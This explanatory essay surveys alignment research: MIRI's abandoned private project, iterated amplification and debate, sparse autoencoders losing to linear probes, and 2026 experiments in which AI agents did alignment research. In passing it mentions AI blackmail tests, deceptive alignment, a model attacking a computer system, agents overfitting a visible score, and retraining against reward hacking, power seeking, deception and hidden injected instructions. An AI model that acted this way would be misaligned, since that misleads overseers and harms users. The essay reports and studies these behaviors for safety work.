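In 2017 MIRI started a separate line of research, most of which it kept private. It wanted to find an alternative to gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks) whose workings people could understand from the start.

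MIRI's leaders expected extra labor to help with the new work. They had only known how to speed up agent foundations with a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares described the new work as "more scalable in researcher hours", since good engineers could build software to test the team's ideas. MIRI also became less strict about requiring new hires to share its research taste. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) gives a goal of adding about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight and was expecting a ninth, for a research team of 20 (MIRI, 2019).

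| Year | MIRI's total spending | What MIRI wrote about the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $2.1 million | work begins |
| 2018 | about $3.75 million | steady and significant progress, but slower than hoped |
| 2019 | about $6 million | steady progress, but disappointingly few results |
| 2020 | about $7.4 million | the project has "largely failed" |

The spending covers all of MIRI's work, including recruitment, a new office and a move during the pandemic, so it overstates the growth in research labor. Still, the team roughly doubled in two years without producing the results its leaders wanted.

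The MIRI researchers' main sign of progress was a sense of growing understanding. At the end of 2019, Soares reported that he felt less confused every week and expected more exciting results before long. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. This sense of understanding had kept growing until shortly before they gave up, so it was poor evidence that the project would succeed.

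Outsiders could not give a better warning because they could not see MIRI's work. MIRI kept it private because it worried that its findings might help others build more powerful AI, and because its researchers said they thought more freely when they did not expect to publish. Soares had listed the loss of outside feedback as a drawback of this policy.

He could not say whether the project failed because of the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The project was a dead end by its own measure, but Soares and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue it. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee gave the personal view that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. That push may have been the last part of the same project.

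Ten times the labor would probably have exposed the problem somewhat sooner. MIRI attributed part of the delay in 2018 to ordinary software difficulties, which coding agents could now reduce. Faster feedback also seems to have helped the researchers abandon the 2017 research. After many of them moved to rural areas in 2020, they reported shorter feedback cycles, experiments that bore more directly on their disagreements, and more changes of direction. The biggest change was abandoning that research.

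The project had no test that would settle whether its theory was sound, and more engineers would not have supplied one. The leaders gave up partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before very powerful AI arrived, but slow progress was consistent with either a sound theory or a flawed one. Faster labor might have exposed a flaw if there was one, or otherwise let them finish in time, at least on the parts of the work that could be done in parallel.

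### Retreat without a refutation

Agent foundations outlasted the private research by more than three years. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priority, for reasons its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. Policymakers and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected.

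MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results soon enough. After 11 years, they had changed their minds about how much time was left, although nobody had refuted the mathematics.

Not everyone agreed that this was a failure. The MIRI employee who wrote about the 2020 push called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. A more critical forum commenter called such theory a castle in the clouds and thought the field had waited far too long to experiment on real models. If the commenter is right, agent foundations was closer to a misdirected success, because its theorems were sound but did not apply to the systems people built.

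A lack of capable AI models limited this research at least as much as a lack of labor did. In 2014 no AI could understand a threat to shut it down, so MIRI could only study the shutdown problem on paper. Anthropic's researchers now study the same concern in real models through their blackmail tests, though without MIRI's mathematics. Similarly, the idea of deceptive alignment comes from a 2019 paper by MIRI researchers and outside collaborators, written before there were language models in which anyone could look for it. Ten times as many mathematicians in 2014 might have stated these problems earlier, but they would still have had no such models to test.

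Abandoning an agenda can also discourage people who might have made it work. A researcher whom MIRI had supported wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher blamed some of MIRI's problems on poor organization and too little attention to earlier research, failures of execution that another group might avoid.

### Splitting questions into small parts

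Christiano instead thought developers could align systems built with ordinary machine learning if people could keep judging the systems' answers as the questions got harder. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of the new model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If every round preserves the person's intentions, the model could surpass human ability while people judge only small steps.

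Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the idea at OpenAI in 2018 on five simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short program written to split each problem took the person's place. The models learned the tasks without anyone giving them the correct answers to the full problems. But each task was well defined and had a known way to split it, so the experiment did not test whether people could split a vaguer question, such as whether a research plan makes sense.

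Ought, a small nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied this with human participants. In one experiment, reported in early 2020, staff wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Together the participants could identify some of the bad arguments, because arguments for false claims contained implausible steps. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

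A calculation with invented numbers shows why disagreement is so damaging. If each participant judges a step correctly 90% of the time, a valid ten-step argument passes every check only 35% of the time. If five people judge each step and the majority decides, the argument passes about 92% of the time, assuming they don't all misread a step because they lack the same context.

Ought's experiments were short of labor because a large tree of questions needs many people. With ten times as many participants, Ought could have tested longer arguments and more ways of splitting them, and so found out sooner where the method failed. But the participants were stand-ins for AI models that did not yet exist, so their difficulties might reflect a flaw in the method or only the trouble people have with fragments of a task.

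GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many of these small tasks itself. Ought moved from experiments with people to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023. It kept the idea of splitting up questions. In early 2023, Ought reported that breaking a task into steps and repairing the steps that failed had raised a language model's accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial from 25% to 65%. The experiments with people are therefore better described as an early attempt at this approach than as a dead end.

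OpenAI also tried the idea on book summarization, a task with no single correct answer. In 2021 a team of seven, including Christiano and Jan Leike, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages, then summarizing the summaries. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the results as highly as an average human summary. The method partly worked, but it may miss a theme that runs through a novel without being visible in any one passage.

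By then Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on how to make a model report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. He and his colleagues considered having AI assistants help the human judges, but described cases where a model would still know things the judges could not work out. They reached this objection by thinking about the worst case, and running ten times as many film-review experiments would probably not have produced it. The objection did not show that splitting questions would fail in practice.

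### Debate comes back

Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, grew out of the same research. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Early experiments at OpenAI used human debaters because language models were not good enough to debate. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem that these experiments had revealed. A dishonest debater could build an argument so large that the honest debater could not find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one.

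This failure was visible, and people found it without capable AI. More human debates might have revealed it earlier, since debaters discovered such tricks by trying to win. But nobody could test how real models would behave in a debate until better models were available.

Researchers later returned to debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate intended to prevent the trick with oversized arguments, under certain mathematical assumptions. Giving up on debate in 2020 would have meant missing both results, the first of which depended on better models and the second on a better idea.

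### The pull of easy problems

Some researchers still think debate is a wrong direction, including John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher who uses it as an example in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares his field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, and that few work on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

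He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on Christiano's problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Progress is easy to see, but its effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure, so over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

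This selection can work quickly. Suppose half of a field's researchers start on hard problems and half on easy ones. In each round of projects, 80% of those on hard problems switch to easy ones, while 10% of those on easy problems switch to hard ones. After one round, 15% of researchers are on hard problems, and the share soon settles at about 11%. If AI agents make each round ten times as fast, the field reaches the same 11% in a tenth of the time.

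Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the important ones, and the calculation would be the same if they were. In his essay he assumes they mostly are not and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also thinks newcomers avoid hard problems when they see no way to start, then rationalize working on easier ones. As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate.

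Many commenters disagreed. One thought Wentworth was far too confident about debate, since nobody had proved that it could not work, and researchers might have stopped at the first apparent obstacle. A reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Others questioned his account of recruitment. He blames university clubs that attract fairly typical students, but only about 20% of the participants in recent rounds of MATS, a large training program for alignment researchers, were undergraduates.

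Another commenter argued that researchers who cling to a hard problem may do as much harm as those who choose an easy one. Theorists often disagree about which problems are central, so most of them must be wrong, and a stubborn theorist could spend years on an irrelevant problem. MIRI's history makes this a serious objection. Its researchers took on what they considered the hard part, but for several years they could not tell whether their new approach was working.

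Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth to people who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. Gao recalled that when GPT-2 appeared in 2019, it was unclear whether a program that wrote stories about unicorns was a step toward general AI or just an amusement. Wentworth replied that most work is bad in most fields, and that his complaint about alignment was that the bad work spreads best. Gao answered that this had also been true of capabilities research, where important papers on larger models initially got little attention.

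The comparison gives some reason for hope, but capabilities researchers were able to settle their dispute by training larger models and seeing what the models could do. Alice and Bob have no similar test of which of them chose better.

Wentworth's account also suggests that known failures are a misleading sample. Suppose a field has 20 wrong directions: 10 fail visibly and 10 are mistaken for successes. If researchers write up half of the visible failures, a historian will find five abandoned directions, all recognized as wrong, and might conclude that researchers always notice their mistakes, when in this field they notice only half. MIRI is also unusual in having publicly explained its retreat. One commenter on Wentworth's essay urged researchers to write up work that had gone nowhere so that others could learn from it.

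Gao and Wentworth agreed more about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks. Gao gave it as an example of work that might turn out well, and Wentworth replied that he did not usually group it with the research he was criticizing. He thought most interpretability research was poor too, but that its researchers rewarded the wrong things less than others did. He wrote that interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times more time than it seemed to have.

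## A test case from interpretability

AI agents could give interpretability ten times the labor, but not the extra time Wentworth thought it needed. Human researchers have already put a great deal of labor into one direction in the field, sparse autoencoders. Between October 2023 and December 2024, they published eight versions of the method. They also trained large collections of autoencoders on open models and built benchmarks to rank them. Early in 2025, two studies found that sparse autoencoders usually performed worse than one of the simplest classifiers in statistics.

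### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

At each token of a text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, some of which are the outputs of individual neurons. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a model by checking which neurons were active. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and found one in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

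The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons, and each concept activates a different pair of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six concepts, and each neuron helps represent three unrelated concepts. This works only if few concepts occur at once. If the concepts for neurons 1–2 and 3–4 appear together, all four neurons are active, as they would be if the concepts for 1–3 and 2–4 appeared together.

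If networks work like this, reading single neurons is hopeless, but a tool might still recover the concepts from the patterns.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. In the four-neuron example, it would have to learn the six pairs from records of the neurons' activity alone.

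Researchers begin by running a large amount of text through the model and recording the activations x at one layer. An encoder converts x into a strength for each feature, f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches a feature off. Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activity that one feature contributes. In the original design, training adjusts the W and b values to minimize

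|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared difference penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the sum penalizes active features, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

Anthropic's early results, now mainly of historical interest, made the method famous. In October 2023, its researchers split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024, they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone could read the passages that activated a feature and see that its name fit. This was good evidence that the features responded to recognizable patterns in text, but weaker evidence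 that the model used them or that they would help catch a misbehaving model.

### Scores without an answer key

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the features with, so researchers mostly graded autoencoders on proxies, such as how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that these measures are easy to optimize but do not necessarily track how well people understand the network.

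Another common test put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual way of reporting this hid the damage. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder in place, and 12 if the layer outputs only zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But for a good model, a half-point increase in loss is large. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

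Leo Gao basically agreed and called such percentages misleadingly big. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also said the warning seemed true, but replied that converting to computing power was hard and that nobody knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without knowing a real network's true features by building artificial data from features they choose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test, in which three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists autoencoders among several methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study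 in which brain scans of a dead salmon, analyzed with standard statistics, showed signs of social emotion.

### Losing to a simple classifier

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders reveal a model's concepts, they should help with a practical task. They chose probing, the method behind the earlier lie detector, and used it to answer yes-or-no questions. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The autoencoder version does the same with a small set of features, usually the 16 or 128 that differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

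The researchers tested whether adding autoencoders as an option alongside five standard methods improved performance on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then tested it on new data, so they couldn't pick the winner with hindsight. With plenty of training data, they chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

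The researchers had expected autoencoders to help little under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and corrupted up to half of the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases.

They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature that seemed to represent living rooms tracked the English phrase more than the concept. It scored 0.99 at detecting "living room" in English sentences, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

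Kantamneni and colleagues also compared all eight designs at probing. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over a year of work on better designs had improved the proxies but had done little or nothing for probing.

In October 2024, Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset. Anthropic's classifiers used information from a whole passage, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their autoencoders the whole passage too, the results looked promising until they also gave the competing classifier a good way to use it.

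| What the autoencoder classifier reads | What its competitor reads | Tasks the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole passage | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever validates better | Whichever validates better | 8.7% |

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to safety. They wanted a classifier that could detect harmful requests even when users disguised them with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. They expected autoencoders to help because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in that data.

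A linear probe trained on about 4,000 prompts scored above 0.99 on the unfamiliar data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They had designed and released widely used autoencoders, so they had little reason to welcome the result. They did not give up the method altogether, because they found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that more work could fix.

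The DeepMind researchers wrote that their own experiment would not have been enough to change their plans, but that several other projects had also found negative results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labeled examples of what it is supposed to detect, so it might find a concept nobody had thought to label. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels's informal account of their study, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might have done worse than a linear probe in these tests. The model may not represent the tested concept at the chosen layer, or may build it from many smaller concepts. A linear probe can combine hundreds of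 weak clues, while the autoencoder version uses only a few features. The commenter therefore thought the results had little bearing on the main uses of autoencoders, in which researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

Another participant accepted this for people who only want to discover features, but had hoped the tool would be more broadly useful. An autoencoder that faithfully finds the model's concepts is less useful in practice if people need different ones. The participant wanted practical tasks that depend on discovery, so that researchers could test this use as well.

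Smith and colleagues made a small discovery of this kind in the DeepMind project. One feature that separated harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe that later performed best.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, where ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period. They thought that only an autoencoder could have revealed such flaws. Then Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large body of text to see what activated it, and this revealed the same flaw. The autoencoder was still more convenient, and Kantamneni and Engels think the probe method could miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

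### Whether neurons mix concepts after all

The probing studies did not test the assumption that had led researchers to autoencoders. Individual neurons are an even simpler baseline, since they need no extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's computations through neurons takes as few components as tracing them through autoencoder features.

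In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature in an image network that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no second published example.

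Cammarata also retrained that network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as natural growth rather than a mixture of jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against putting too much confidence in the number.

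A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence from a different model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

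Critics have so far tested only part of this case. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading everything a large model does would therefore take much more work than reading a small one, even if every neuron were clear. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the separate concern that the findings depend on the prompts researchers choose. This matters because people want interpretability partly to anticipate behavior in untested situations.

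In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap studied the narrower question of what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Though these inputs are unrelated, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

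Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept now and a different one later, so this does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also confirmed that facts are spread across many neurons, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

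*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares neurons with simpler methods, a test that came late for autoencoders. It reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So even if Cammarata is right that autoencoders were built to untangle something that was mostly not tangled, going back to neurons does not remove the advantage of a simple classifier when people know what they are looking for.

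### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-running main goal of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team also has more urgent work. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system.

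These are reasons for putting other work first, but they do not show that networks cannot be decomposed or settle whether neurons or autoencoder features are the better components. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Smith wrote with Nanda and others, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments give feedback.

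One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a model's activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training score is again how accurately the activation is rebuilt, which had been a poor guide to how useful sparse autoencoders were.

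This time, the paper that introduced the tool included a practical comparison, in which AI agents equipped with the tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

### What delayed the comparison

Researchers were using linear probes by 2016, so they could have compared them with sparse autoencoders as soon as the first autoencoders for language models appeared in autumn 2023. Outsiders could make the comparison on larger models once Google released its collection of autoencoders in 2024. Two groups reported in 2024 that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on narrower tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not publish their broad comparison until February 2025, about 16 months after Anthropic's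 first results.

A shortage of labor is unlikely to explain the delay. Linear probes take little compute to train, and Kantamneni and Engels did their study in a mentoring program while much of the field was building new autoencoders. The proxies probably contributed more to the delay, because they gave researchers something to improve and made progress seem steady. Most of the early successes on practical tasks were also single examples, and the quality of the competing methods varied.

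Researchers' hopes mattered too. Kantamneni and Engels admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that they were misled by promising results several times until they tried a stronger competing method.

Faster research labor could have helped with that last step if agents had been told to look for the strongest competitor to every apparent success, because they could have tried many in a day. If they had been told to improve the reconstruction score instead, they would more likely have added dozens of designs to the existing eight.

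To see how much this instruction matters, suppose a field completes 50 projects a year and 2% of them include a demanding comparison with a simple method. The first such comparison arrives after a year, on average. With ten times as many projects and the same percentage, it arrives after about five weeks. But if nearly all the extra projects try to raise the usual score, the share might fall to 0.2%. The first comparison would then still take a year on average, and by that time the field would have built 500 projects on the untested assumption instead of 50.

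The return to studying neurons is a better argument for faster research labor. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure. Tigges and colleagues had better tools and AI agents that could run experiments on a neuron and test their own descriptions of it. Human researchers could hardly have examined so many neurons with the same care.

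Studying the car and the dog neurons, however, did not require labor on that scale. Someone had to ask whether any later neuron recovered the car from that one circuit, and Cammarata published an answer six years after the paper that made the circuit famous.

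## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In the neuron studies, people chose the method and AI agents applied it on a large scale. Anthropic has also let agents come up with their own methods. In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave teams of agents an alignment problem and a way to score solutions.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, by Wen and colleagues, was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They use this setup to study how people could train AI systems that outperform them. Many of the weak model's labels are wrong, and a good method produces a strong model that outperforms the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

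In this case the student was about eight times the size of the teacher. On the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (best case − teacher)

The best case is how well the same student does when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the best case is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

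Researchers can calculate the PGR only because they have the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. They would not have such answers for a system that knew more than any person. A small model's mistakes may also differ from the mistakes people make. If so, a method could reach a PGR of 1 in these experiments and still fail with human teachers.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in model usage and training.

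The agents had more freedom than the people, who only tuned existing methods, and the agents also worked more hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days work about 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, excluding computing. So the two efforts cost roughly the same, but the agents achieved much more for the money.

The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test part of the development process, so the agents could fit their methods to its questions.

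Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One, which scored 0.78, estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, combines each of the teacher's labels with the student's initial prediction, and trains the student on the corrected labels. Another, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the similarities the student finds between examples. Wen and colleagues found this second idea "alien", though they could follow it. They say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

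The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is direct evidence that people misjudge approaches, and that experiments that take little effort can correct these misjudgments when the results can be scored. A team with less labor would have tried only the directions it believed in and might never have learned that it was wrong about the others.

### Vague directions and fixed ideas

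Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. These agents soon settled on similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and made much less progress. According to Anthropic, the agents without suggestions still reached a final score almost three times the human one, which would put it a little below 0.69.

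To track this convergence, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the agents were spread across the families. Entropy is about 3.2 bits when nine agents pursue nine different families and zero when they all pursue the same one. It fell quickly among the agents without suggestions, but giving agents different starting points largely prevented this.

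More detailed guidance did not help the agents in development runs. Progress was much worse when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. The pool contained too many variations on a few favorites, and many ideas that sounded well founded did not work. An agent committed to such an idea kept working on it when it should have moved on because of early results. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also held the agents back, because they could not stop to check a doubtful assumption with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these findings at full scale.

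The same runs suggested a way agents could avoid giving up on a direction too soon. A simple automated search might keep high-scoring ideas, alter them slightly and drop the rest. If a sound idea scores badly because a setting made the training unstable, that search may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. The new score is a more reliable guide to whether the direction is wrong.

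Even a careful agent can judge a research direction only by testing it on the models it has. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on the small models in this experiment, but Wen and colleagues think it might work on more capable ones.

### Other tasks and a production model

Agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score may find methods that work only for that score. To check for this, the researchers took two of the agents' best methods for judging chatbot replies and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the models had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

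The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, and the student was much weaker at coding. Based on the mathematics test alone, both methods would have seemed general.

Wen and colleagues then tried the method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data. It improved the result by half a point, which is within random variation. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's initial preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-word choice between two answers. They had tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence against the agents' work as a whole. But it shows that months of apparent progress on small models could be worth little on a model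 people use.

The researchers could see this failure because the production model had its own held-out test, which was not available while the agents were developing the method. Faster labor helped here because the agents produced a candidate in days, and the researchers quickly found that it did not carry over to the production model.

### Ten alignment failures

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of misbehavior that were closer to everyday complaints about AI: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

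Four other agents first surveyed the literature. The five researchers' assistants then each repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. They could see each other's results on a leaderboard, and they continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehavior. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the distance from the original model to a perfect result that the new model had covered. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product:

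(a × b × c)^(1/3)

A method that covers 50%, 40% and 20% of the distance on the three benchmarks scores about 34%. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero, even if it covers 90% of the distance on the other two and so has an ordinary average of 60%.

For every kind of misbehavior, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. The improvements persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and also appeared in nearly all of the conversational audits. But when the agents worked against a single benchmark, their method did not generalize. Anthropic's narrow fix for blackmail had also failed to generalize.

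The held-out benchmark for hidden instructions tested the agents' model in a new setting, where it had to resist attacks while using software tools. The one for power seeking was less strict because its new games came from a collection that the agents had already worked against. The audits are stronger evidence than the benchmarks because the auditing model made up its own scenarios, and Chen and colleagues did not use the results to choose which methods to report.

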